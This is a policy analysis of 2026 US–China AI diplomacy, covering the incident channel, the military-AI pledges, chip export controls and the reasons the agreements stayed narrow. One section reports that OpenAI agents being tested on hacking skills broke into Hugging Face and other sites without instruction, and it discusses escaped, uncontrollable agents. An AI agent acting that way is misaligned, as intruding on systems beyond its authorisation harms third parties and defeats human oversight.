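The presidents went further in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke publicly of an AI dialogue, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, The Standard reported. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo says the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks. Before the summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had treated reopening dialogue as only the starting point and asked whether the presidents could move on to practical cooperation and risk management.

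Commentators give opposite reasons for Trump's interest. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media said he wanted talks because he feared that China was winning the AI race, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. The Shanghai partnerships can't be the original reason, because the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier.

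### One agreement, two names

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments again published separate lists of results, so the AI agreement rests on parallel readouts. *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, sets out the AI passage of the White House fact sheet. The newspaper's *下個月「美中AI對話」將討論什麼？* quotes China's eight-point list, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives its substance in English.

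| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of super intelligence (SI) | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
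| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term |

The two accounts differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry continued to say "AI", but replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and that the two sides could discuss the matter further as the technology developed.

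The wording could matter when officials define an incident. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean systems far more capable than people, so a channel for SI incidents might cover almost nothing that exists today if read literally. Trump's administration, however, uses the term for AI in general, and both governments probably mean the same range of systems.

Chinese officials have since made a small concession on wording. In their September readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), both presidents speak of *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence). In the November readout, Trump speaks of *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence), while Xi still uses *rengong zhineng*.

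In the September readout, Xi also proposed that the two countries "continue" their AI dialogue, prevent misuse and keep the technology under human control. He said they should develop their own strengths rather than guard against each other, which sounds like a complaint about export controls. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

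### Finance officials take over

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, also lead the new dialogue. They held its first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI exchange on 21 September, several days before the two governments announced the dialogue. American officials seem not to count that session as the first, since Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that they described the November talks as the first.

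A cabinet secretary and a vice premier can settle questions that the delegates in Geneva could only report to their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva, now has little role in the arrangements. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokeswoman told him to ask "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

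The disadvantage is that AI safety now depends on the trade relationship. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a collapse in the trade talks could end the AI dialogue too. Mint reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department issued in November. The Chinese side can therefore raise its main grievance with someone who has influence over it. That might make a bargain possible, but it also makes it easier for chips to dominate the agenda, as they did in Geneva.

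China still wants the United Nations in charge of global rules. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the new mechanism looked more like an American idea, limited to safety and warnings, than the broad multilateral approach China had favoured. Guo answered that China was willing to keep talking to Washington but regarded the UN as the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

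### What the runaway agents changed

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks online by itself. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, as AFP recounts in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the best-known case, in July, agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

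Such incidents give two governments a new way to misread each other. A victim can often trace an intrusion to a country, but it cannot easily tell whether a spy agency, a criminal or an escaped AI agent was responsible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". He called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction".

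The incidents probably explain the channel better than they explain the dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the channel appeared in the September results, after the attack. Both sides also describe the channel as a way to deal with such incidents. Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, wrote on 2 October that both countries would need to know at once if a model escaped or went out of control. It called the channel a first step towards meeting that need.

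This is a marked change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegates, by the American account, had dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry.

### What would happen when someone calls?

The September texts do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover "a stolen model", "an AI-enabled intrusion" or "a market crash", and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model would fall to counter-intelligence officials, an intrusion to cyber defence officials, and a market crash to the finance officials who negotiated the agreement.

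Yuyuan Tantian's article gives the fullest public list of the open questions. Citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, it says that time had been too short in September and that the next session would take up the details:

- which situations count as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
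- how the AI talks fit into wider exchanges between the two countries, with China taking a full part.

American officials had published no agenda of their own when the article appeared.

The details would matter if, for example, a Chinese power company found an intruder in its control systems and traced it to rented servers in the United States. Chinese officials would first have to decide whether this was an AI incident or an ordinary cyberattack, perhaps before anyone knew what the intruder was. They would then call their American contact, who would have to find out which company, if any, had lost control of an agent. That could be slow, since OpenAI took until 20 July to trace the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July to its own agents.

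Suppose the American then calls back and says that the intruder was an escaped agent. Beijing has little reason to believe this, because a government caught in a deliberate attack would say the same. The explanation becomes credible only if the Americans also do something that involves a sacrifice or is easy to check, such as shutting the agent down at an agreed minute or handing over its activity logs. A rival might learn from the logs how the system works, so a government would want to decide in advance what it was willing to share.

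Early warning has a similar problem. If a government reports an escape before the other side notices, it admits that one of its companies has lost control of a powerful system and reveals something about what that system can do. Without a duty to report by a deadline, each side will be tempted to wait and see whether the problem goes away.

The other government may also not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a secure line. A channel for AI incidents would be most useful at a tense time like that.

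Officials were still describing the notification mechanism as unfinished in November. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two governments were setting up direct lines to warn each other of serious incidents. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he hoped to advance this in Shenzhen and to compare how the two countries test advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

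### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

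These versions differ greatly in scope. The first covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, including an air-defence battery's choice to fire at an incoming missile, while the last covers only the start of a major operation. A general who approved an invasion would satisfy the last version even if drones then chose all their own targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve the whole operation or each attack. On the narrow reading, the promise would change nothing, since no army is known to begin major operations without a human order.

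Beijing's account does not contain the military point. According to the full Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The remark comes at the end of a paragraph, after drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. The only commitment the readout attributes to both sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows the same gap between Xinhua's English version and Bessent's words.

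There is no American text to compare it with. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* could cite only a Chinese readout when it was published. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work in practice.

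| Occasion | What people must control | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, as a shared position |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI technology in general | China, as Xi's remark |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | China, as Xi's remark |
| CNBC interview, November 2026 | Military decisions or major military actions | One American official, as a shared position |

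Beijing's readout does not confirm the military point. Xi may have agreed to it privately and preferred not to publish it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which would be one reason for silence. Another possible explanation is that Bessent made a general exchange sound more definite than it was. Trump's description supports this. *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on the technology would be good and, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions.

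Bessent's statement is broader than the Lima affirmation, since major military actions include launching a nuclear weapon, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The Lima sentence appeared in almost identical words in three official texts after months of negotiation. Washington would have no Chinese document to cite if a Chinese officer ignored Bessent's version.

### Joint guardrails without global rules

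Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to the NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The promise was unusual for a president who has argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He was milder at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he said "we have to watch it" and "we have to cherish it".

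The two positions are compatible if Trump objects mainly to other countries having a say, since he could veto a deal with Xi but not the decisions of a UN body. But that objection means the disagreement from Geneva over who should write the rules has, if anything, widened. Biden's officials had worked through the UN on some AI questions, and Xi's officials still call it the main channel.

Bessent also insisted that the military understanding would not reduce the competition. He said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

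Separately, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met together in Shenzhen for the first time and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Nuclear weapons, which the Lima affirmation covered, are therefore still under discussion, though nothing reported from the meeting connects that discussion to AI.

### The session due in November

The dialogue session that the two governments had promised for November was a meeting of officials, separate from the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen. The Taiwanese newspaper report UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

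It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th. If they did not, the new dialogue missed its first deadline. If they did, the meeting should be judged by whether they settled any of the questions about the channel, such as what to report and to whom.

At the end of November 2026, the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that success should be judged by whether officials could turn the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements. He thought frequent summits were worthwhile only if they reduced "the need for presidential intervention in every dispute".

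### A continuation or a new start?

Most of the evidence suggests that the 2026 dialogue is a new start. It has new leaders and a new institutional home, its session numbering has restarted, and the September texts do not describe it as the successor to the Geneva talks. Trump and Xi agreed to it through their own meetings, independently of the earlier talks and about eighteen months after Lima.

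Xi provides most of the continuity. He was a party to every understanding from 2014 on, and his officials still refer to human control, but in broader and vaguer terms. In 2024 the Chinese readout said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 readout says only that AI should stay under human control, which hardly anyone would dispute and which commits the Chinese military to nothing specific.

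The new dialogue has already survived one modest shock. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Yet Xi met Trump as planned and spoke of cooperation on AI. By contrast, Beijing had suspended climate talks in 2022 and nuclear arms talks in 2024 over Taiwan. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI dialogue's resilience, because China was hosting the summit and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Trump.

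The interruption mainly caused delay. The Geneva talks had produced no agreed text or joint project for Trump to abandon, but the American delegates had already called for "open lines of communication" on AI risk. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face more than two years later, the two governments had no dedicated line for such incidents. A second round of talks in 2024 or 2025 might have created one. It might just as easily have become another argument about chips, since the hacking incidents of 2026 seem to have done more than anything the Americans said in Geneva to make Chinese officials take runaway systems seriously.

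## Why did the agreements stay narrow?

Analysts in the two countries offer six main explanations, and many hold more than one. The cases were narrow in different ways. The 2014 climate announcement lacked depth more than breadth, the Lima affirmation lacked both, and the Geneva talks produced no promises.

### Fear that the rival gains more

An agreement can benefit both countries and still fail because one government thinks the other would benefit more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Suppose that exchanging safety methods would be worth 2 points to the United States and 3 to China. If each government counts only its own gain, both accept. But a government may subtract a fraction, *k*, of its rival's gain from its own, because the rival could use that gain against it. The exchange is then worth 2 − 3*k* to the United States, so it refuses if *k* is more than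 two-thirds.

For emissions, *k* is probably small, because China's cuts help Americans and give China no weapon. It is much larger for AI, because models that write software can also find security flaws and help armies.

Trump stated this reasoning plainly after Xi's visit in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News, estimating the American lead at a year or more. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Limits on AI would tend to keep the two countries in their current positions, so the country that is behind has a reason to refuse them. The Chinese suspicion that Washington wants to keep China in second place is therefore also a concern about relative gains.

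The relative-gains explanation fits Geneva best. Climate policy raised some of the same fear, as the United States had charged duties on Chinese solar panels since 2012 and American critics called the 2014 announcement one-sided. But the fear was much milder, and Xi still promised little beyond his existing plans, so relative gains can't explain all three cases.

### Export controls, from 2022 to 2026

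Washington acts on this fear mainly through export controls. American officials had been tightening them since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, but the rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking machines, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes.

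The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences. A company must apply for one before it ships a listed product to China, and BIS can refuse. BIS also applies the rules to many products that foreign companies make with American technology. In a later notice, BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

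Officials have revised the rules repeatedly, often within weeks of a summit:

| Date | Main change | Nearest Biden–Xi or Trump–Xi meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Bali, 38 days later |
| 17 October 2023 | New test for chips; more machines and countries | Woodside, 29 days later |
| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more machines | Lima, 16 days earlier |
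| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing (the "AI Diffusion Rule"), never enforced | Lima, two months earlier |
| 29 September 2025 | Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies; suspended that November | Busan, 31 days later |
| 13 January 2026 | A loosening: some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Busan, 75 days earlier |
| 16 November 2026 | Chips in overseas data centres | Shenzhen, 3 days later |

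The 2023 revision shows why the rules keep growing. The first version restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia designed models for China with slower links. BIS then replaced that test with one based on computing power relative to a chip's size, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China indirectly, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

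Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the next rule, which extended export controls to the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. China retaliated that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in chips and military equipment.

Trump has both tightened and loosened export controls. The American blacklist included about 1,100 Chinese firms when his September 2025 rule automatically extended it to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year after the two governments reached a trade truce, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). In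 January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, case by case. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS (2026).

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He adds that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign capacity would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Smuggled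 chips would supply another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need a licence to obtain advanced chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. The November rule targeted renting such chips and took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

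Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

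The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts renting that much capacity to Chinese companies, it needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving them have 90 days to get one.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, on different terms. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will judge data-centre applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves and how well it catches evasion.

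### Can controls and talks run together?

American officials under both presidents have said that a government can withhold its best chips from a rival and still work with it wherever their interests align. In Lima, Jake Sullivan told reporters that the export controls affected only "a very small fraction" of trade with China, according to the White House transcript. He said they covered high-end chips with national security uses and were not an attempt to cut economic ties.

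Scott Bessent made a similar case in New York on 10 November 2026, six days before the data-centre rule that his department helped write. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, but that talks could "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The argument works best for promises that transfer no technology, such as keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch, which is useful whichever country has the better chips.

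Chinese officials and scholars object that the controls defeat the purpose of talking, partly because they cast doubt on Washington's motives. If Washington is holding back China's AI industry, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that its safety proposals have the same aim. After the Geneva talks, Chinese experts said the United States would have to give up "technological protectionism" and work towards common solutions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

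They also argue that each new control goes against the last agreement. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry complained that the guidance undermined that month's trade talks in Geneva, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). In November 2026, the ministry said the data-centre rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports. Beijing gains less from agreements with Washington if they don't restrain the controls.

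The evidence partly supports both sides. Export controls have not stopped the presidents from meeting, and Xi accepted both the Lima sentence and the 2026 incident channel while the controls were in force. But discussion of the controls took up much of the only round of the Geneva talks. It is hard to say how much more China would have agreed to without them. The two governments had made no agreement on AI before the controls began in October 2022 either, though the subject seemed less urgent then.

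The two governments have bargained over export controls, but neither has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on dangerous AI. In the October 2025 truce, Washington paused the expansion of its export list and Beijing paused new restrictions on processed rare earths, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The Business Times describes a continuing tacit exchange, in which the United States shows restraint on technology controls in return for Chinese minerals.

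### Taiwan and other quarrels

Linkage means using one subject to apply pressure on another. Beijing suspended climate talks in 2022 and nuclear arms talks in 2024, both over Taiwan. Suspending talks is an attractive protest because it is visible and requires little sacrifice. Manoj Harjani wrote for RSIS after Geneva that it was "impossible to fully compartmentalise" a subject such as AI from wider relations. Dexter Roberts, of the Atlantic Council, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else "other than maybe Taiwan".

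Geneva again fits this explanation best, because Chinese officials raised the chip dispute there. Lima is the hardest case to explain this way, because Xi accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons four months after his government had broken off nuclear talks. The 2014 climate talks also continued despite a serious quarrel that May, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber security.

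Beijing can keep issues separate when it wants to. It threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 chip rule, then on 24 November extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University, said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, described this as "having some patience". Xi also had a domestic reason to avoid a confrontation, as he faces a major Communist Party congress in 2027.

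Linkage therefore explains the interruptions better than it explains the contents of the agreements. It may have affected the contents indirectly, if officials who expected a suspension avoided joint projects that need years of steady work, but there is little direct evidence of this.

### What each government wanted

Karman Lucero is the main proponent of the view that the two governments wanted different things from AI diplomacy. He writes in Project Syndicate that the American government sought voluntary standards and agreements on particular dangers, such as autonomous weapons, AI-assisted biological attacks and powerful systems held by private groups.

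China's priorities were access to technology and a say in global rules. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and put forward its own resolution at the UN. In a declaration issued in Shanghai in 2024, it asserted every country's right to "independent development". The Geneva meeting largely produced two lists of complaints because each side kept raising a subject that the other didn't want to negotiate.

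Different aims do not always prevent a deal. In 2014 Obama wanted a public Chinese target, and Xi wanted recognition that China was still a developing country. Each could give the other what it wanted without giving up much, so the difference helped them agree. In Geneva, Chinese officials wanted relief from export controls, which the Americans had ruled out in advance because they feared what China would do with the chips. Different aims were an obstacle there mainly because of relative gains, the concern that a deal would help China more than the United States.

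After Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip, Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times. If he is right, Chinese leaders may care more about ending their dependence on American decisions than about buying the chips on offer.

American aims have changed as well. Trump said in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", which is hard to reconcile with a policy of limiting the most powerful systems. According to the White House fact sheet from that summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the new dialogue will cover "risks and benefits". That wording can accommodate both governments' interests without giving priority to either.

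### Promises that are hard to check

A government is less likely to give up something valuable if its rival could cheat undetected. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions, but they can learn very little about the software in its command centres. Lucero also points out that a president decides on the use of a nuclear weapon but does not approve every drone strike, so each government would need to know how the other's forces would carry out a ban on autonomous weapons.

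The incident channel has a simpler version of the same problem, because a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose.

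The difficulty of verification best fits the Lima statement, where it may help explain why the sentence on human control leaves out warning systems and other software. But no one can verify a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons either, and both presidents affirmed human control of it. The Biden administration had also made its broader 2022 pledge without any means of inspection. Verification seems to matter most when keeping a promise would require a government to give up something it values, and in 2024 the two governments made no such promise.

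The 2014 announcement is the clearest case in which easier checking did not produce a more demanding promise. Analysts could measure China's emissions reasonably well, yet Xi promised a peak without saying how high it would be.

Computing power may be easier to monitor than software. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. Two governments that wanted to limit the largest training runs could use similar records, although the smuggling estimates suggest that these records would miss some chips.

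### Senators, successors and rival departments

Domestic politics explains the American side of the climate deal well. A treaty could not have passed the Senate, so Obama made his promises without one, and Trump could drop them.

Lucero finds a different constraint on AI, the US government's limited power over private companies. In his 2023 executive order, Biden told federal agencies what to do about AI but did not try to regulate private use of it, probably because his officials thought they lacked the authority. Congress would have struggled to pass a general law, and recent Supreme Court decisions suggested that judges might treat some computer code as protected speech. The American delegates in Geneva could therefore have promised little on behalf of the companies building the most powerful systems.

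Chinese officials have more power over companies than American officials do, but less freedom to explore ideas. Lucero writes that since the government's crackdown on technology firms in 2021 and 2022, few Chinese experts or executives have dared to contradict national policy. They still argue among themselves, but the party leadership decides what to raise with Washington.

Domestic politics also influenced the timing of the November 2026 chip rule. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia amid a scandal. Chen Hong, of East China Normal University, blamed "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. This explanation suits a Chinese state newspaper, but Bessent's public criticism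 of the Commerce Department over chips that same month lends it some support.

This explanation fits the Lima statement poorly. An American president commands the nuclear forces and needs no Senate vote to promise human control of them, and Biden had already promised more than the Lima sentence contains. Changes of president also explain interruptions in the talks better than they explain the narrowness of the agreements. Harjani warned in May 2024 that Trump might suspend the AI talks. They did lapse, but in 2026 Trump agreed to an incident channel, which Biden's officials had never obtained.

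### Promising what one already intends

Negotiators who need a result for a summit look first for promises that neither side minds keeping. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reasoned this way when he told VOA that a conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit" for the 2026 talks.

Lima is the best example, and China's 2014 peak date is another. The American climate target fits less well, because Obama promised considerably more than the country later did.

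The Geneva talks are the main evidence against this explanation. An American official had publicly asked China for a promise of human control shortly before the talks, yet the delegates left without one, even though it would have been easy to keep.

The explanation is also incomplete because it covers which promises governments will make when they can't agree on harder ones, but not why they can't agree.

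### Was narrowness a merit?

Some analysts think small agreements were the right choice. Lucero considered AI too broad for any single treaty and favoured "multiple, targeted bargains". McGuire thought that the modest results of September 2026 might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation.

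They argue that a small promise between rivals requires little trust, and that breaking it gives neither side much advantage. It also gives politicians at home less to attack. Lucero cites the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which did not reduce either arsenal but gave leaders a way to talk in the next emergency. Triolo thought that an AI incident channel could also stay useful in a tense period, provided the two governments protected the sensitive information passed through it.

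Others doubt that modest agreements deal with the main dangers. Harjani wrote that international efforts on AI up to May 2024 had brought governments no closer to binding rules, and that countries still put national security ahead of managing the risks of military AI. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year but said it would not change the United States' decision to pursue strategic competition, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Lima sentence does not cover software that might mislead a president, and no agreement between the two countries limits how powerful an AI system a company may build.

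Small promises do not always last, either. The Diplomat noted that several informal US–China deals had collapsed during 2025 because the two sides disagreed about the terms. Lucero gave cooperation against fentanyl as an example of a successful targeted bargain, but by October 2025 fentanyl was part of a new dispute over tariffs.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate breadth (how many subjects an agreement covers) from depth (how much it requires of governments). The Kigali Amendment covers only HFCs, but it is binding and has outlasted several changes of president, which supports the case for covering one subject at a time. The Lima affirmation has lasted too, as far as anyone can tell, but its survival is weaker evidence because it required almost nothing of either government.

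### The six explanations compared

| Explanation | Climate, 2014 | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gains more | Weak: both benefit from lower emissions | Strong: chips and models are what they compete over | Weak: the promise transfers no technology |
| Hard to check | Weak: emissions are measurable | Weak: no one proposed a limit to check | Partial: may have kept warning software out |
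| Domestic politics | Strong for the United States | Partial: little authority over companies | Weak: Biden had already promised more |
| Linkage | Weak: talks survived a hacking dispute | Strong: China raised the controls | Weak: nuclear talks were already suspended |
| Different aims | Weak: each could give what the other wanted | Strong: Washington had ruled out China's main request | Partial: China was wary of an American idea |
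| Promising what one intends | Strong for China, partial for the United States | Weak: even an easy promise failed | Strong: both claimed to have human control already |

Fear of the rival's gains best explains why the AI talks produced so little. Linkage and the two sides' different aims also fit the Geneva talks, but both affected the talks mainly through the export controls, which exist because of that fear. The best explanation for China's climate target and the Lima affirmation is that leaders promised what they already intended to do.

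Domestic politics is the next most important explanation. It explains why Obama avoided a treaty and why American promises were easy to abandon, but very little about Lima. The difficulty of checking compliance has hardly been tested as an explanation, because neither government has yet offered the other a promise about AI that would require it to give up something significant. If one did, this difficulty would probably matter much more.

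This ranking is a judgement based on three cases in which several causes operated at once. If the United States and China agreed to limit their most capable models while the chip controls stayed in force, that would be strong evidence against the ranking.
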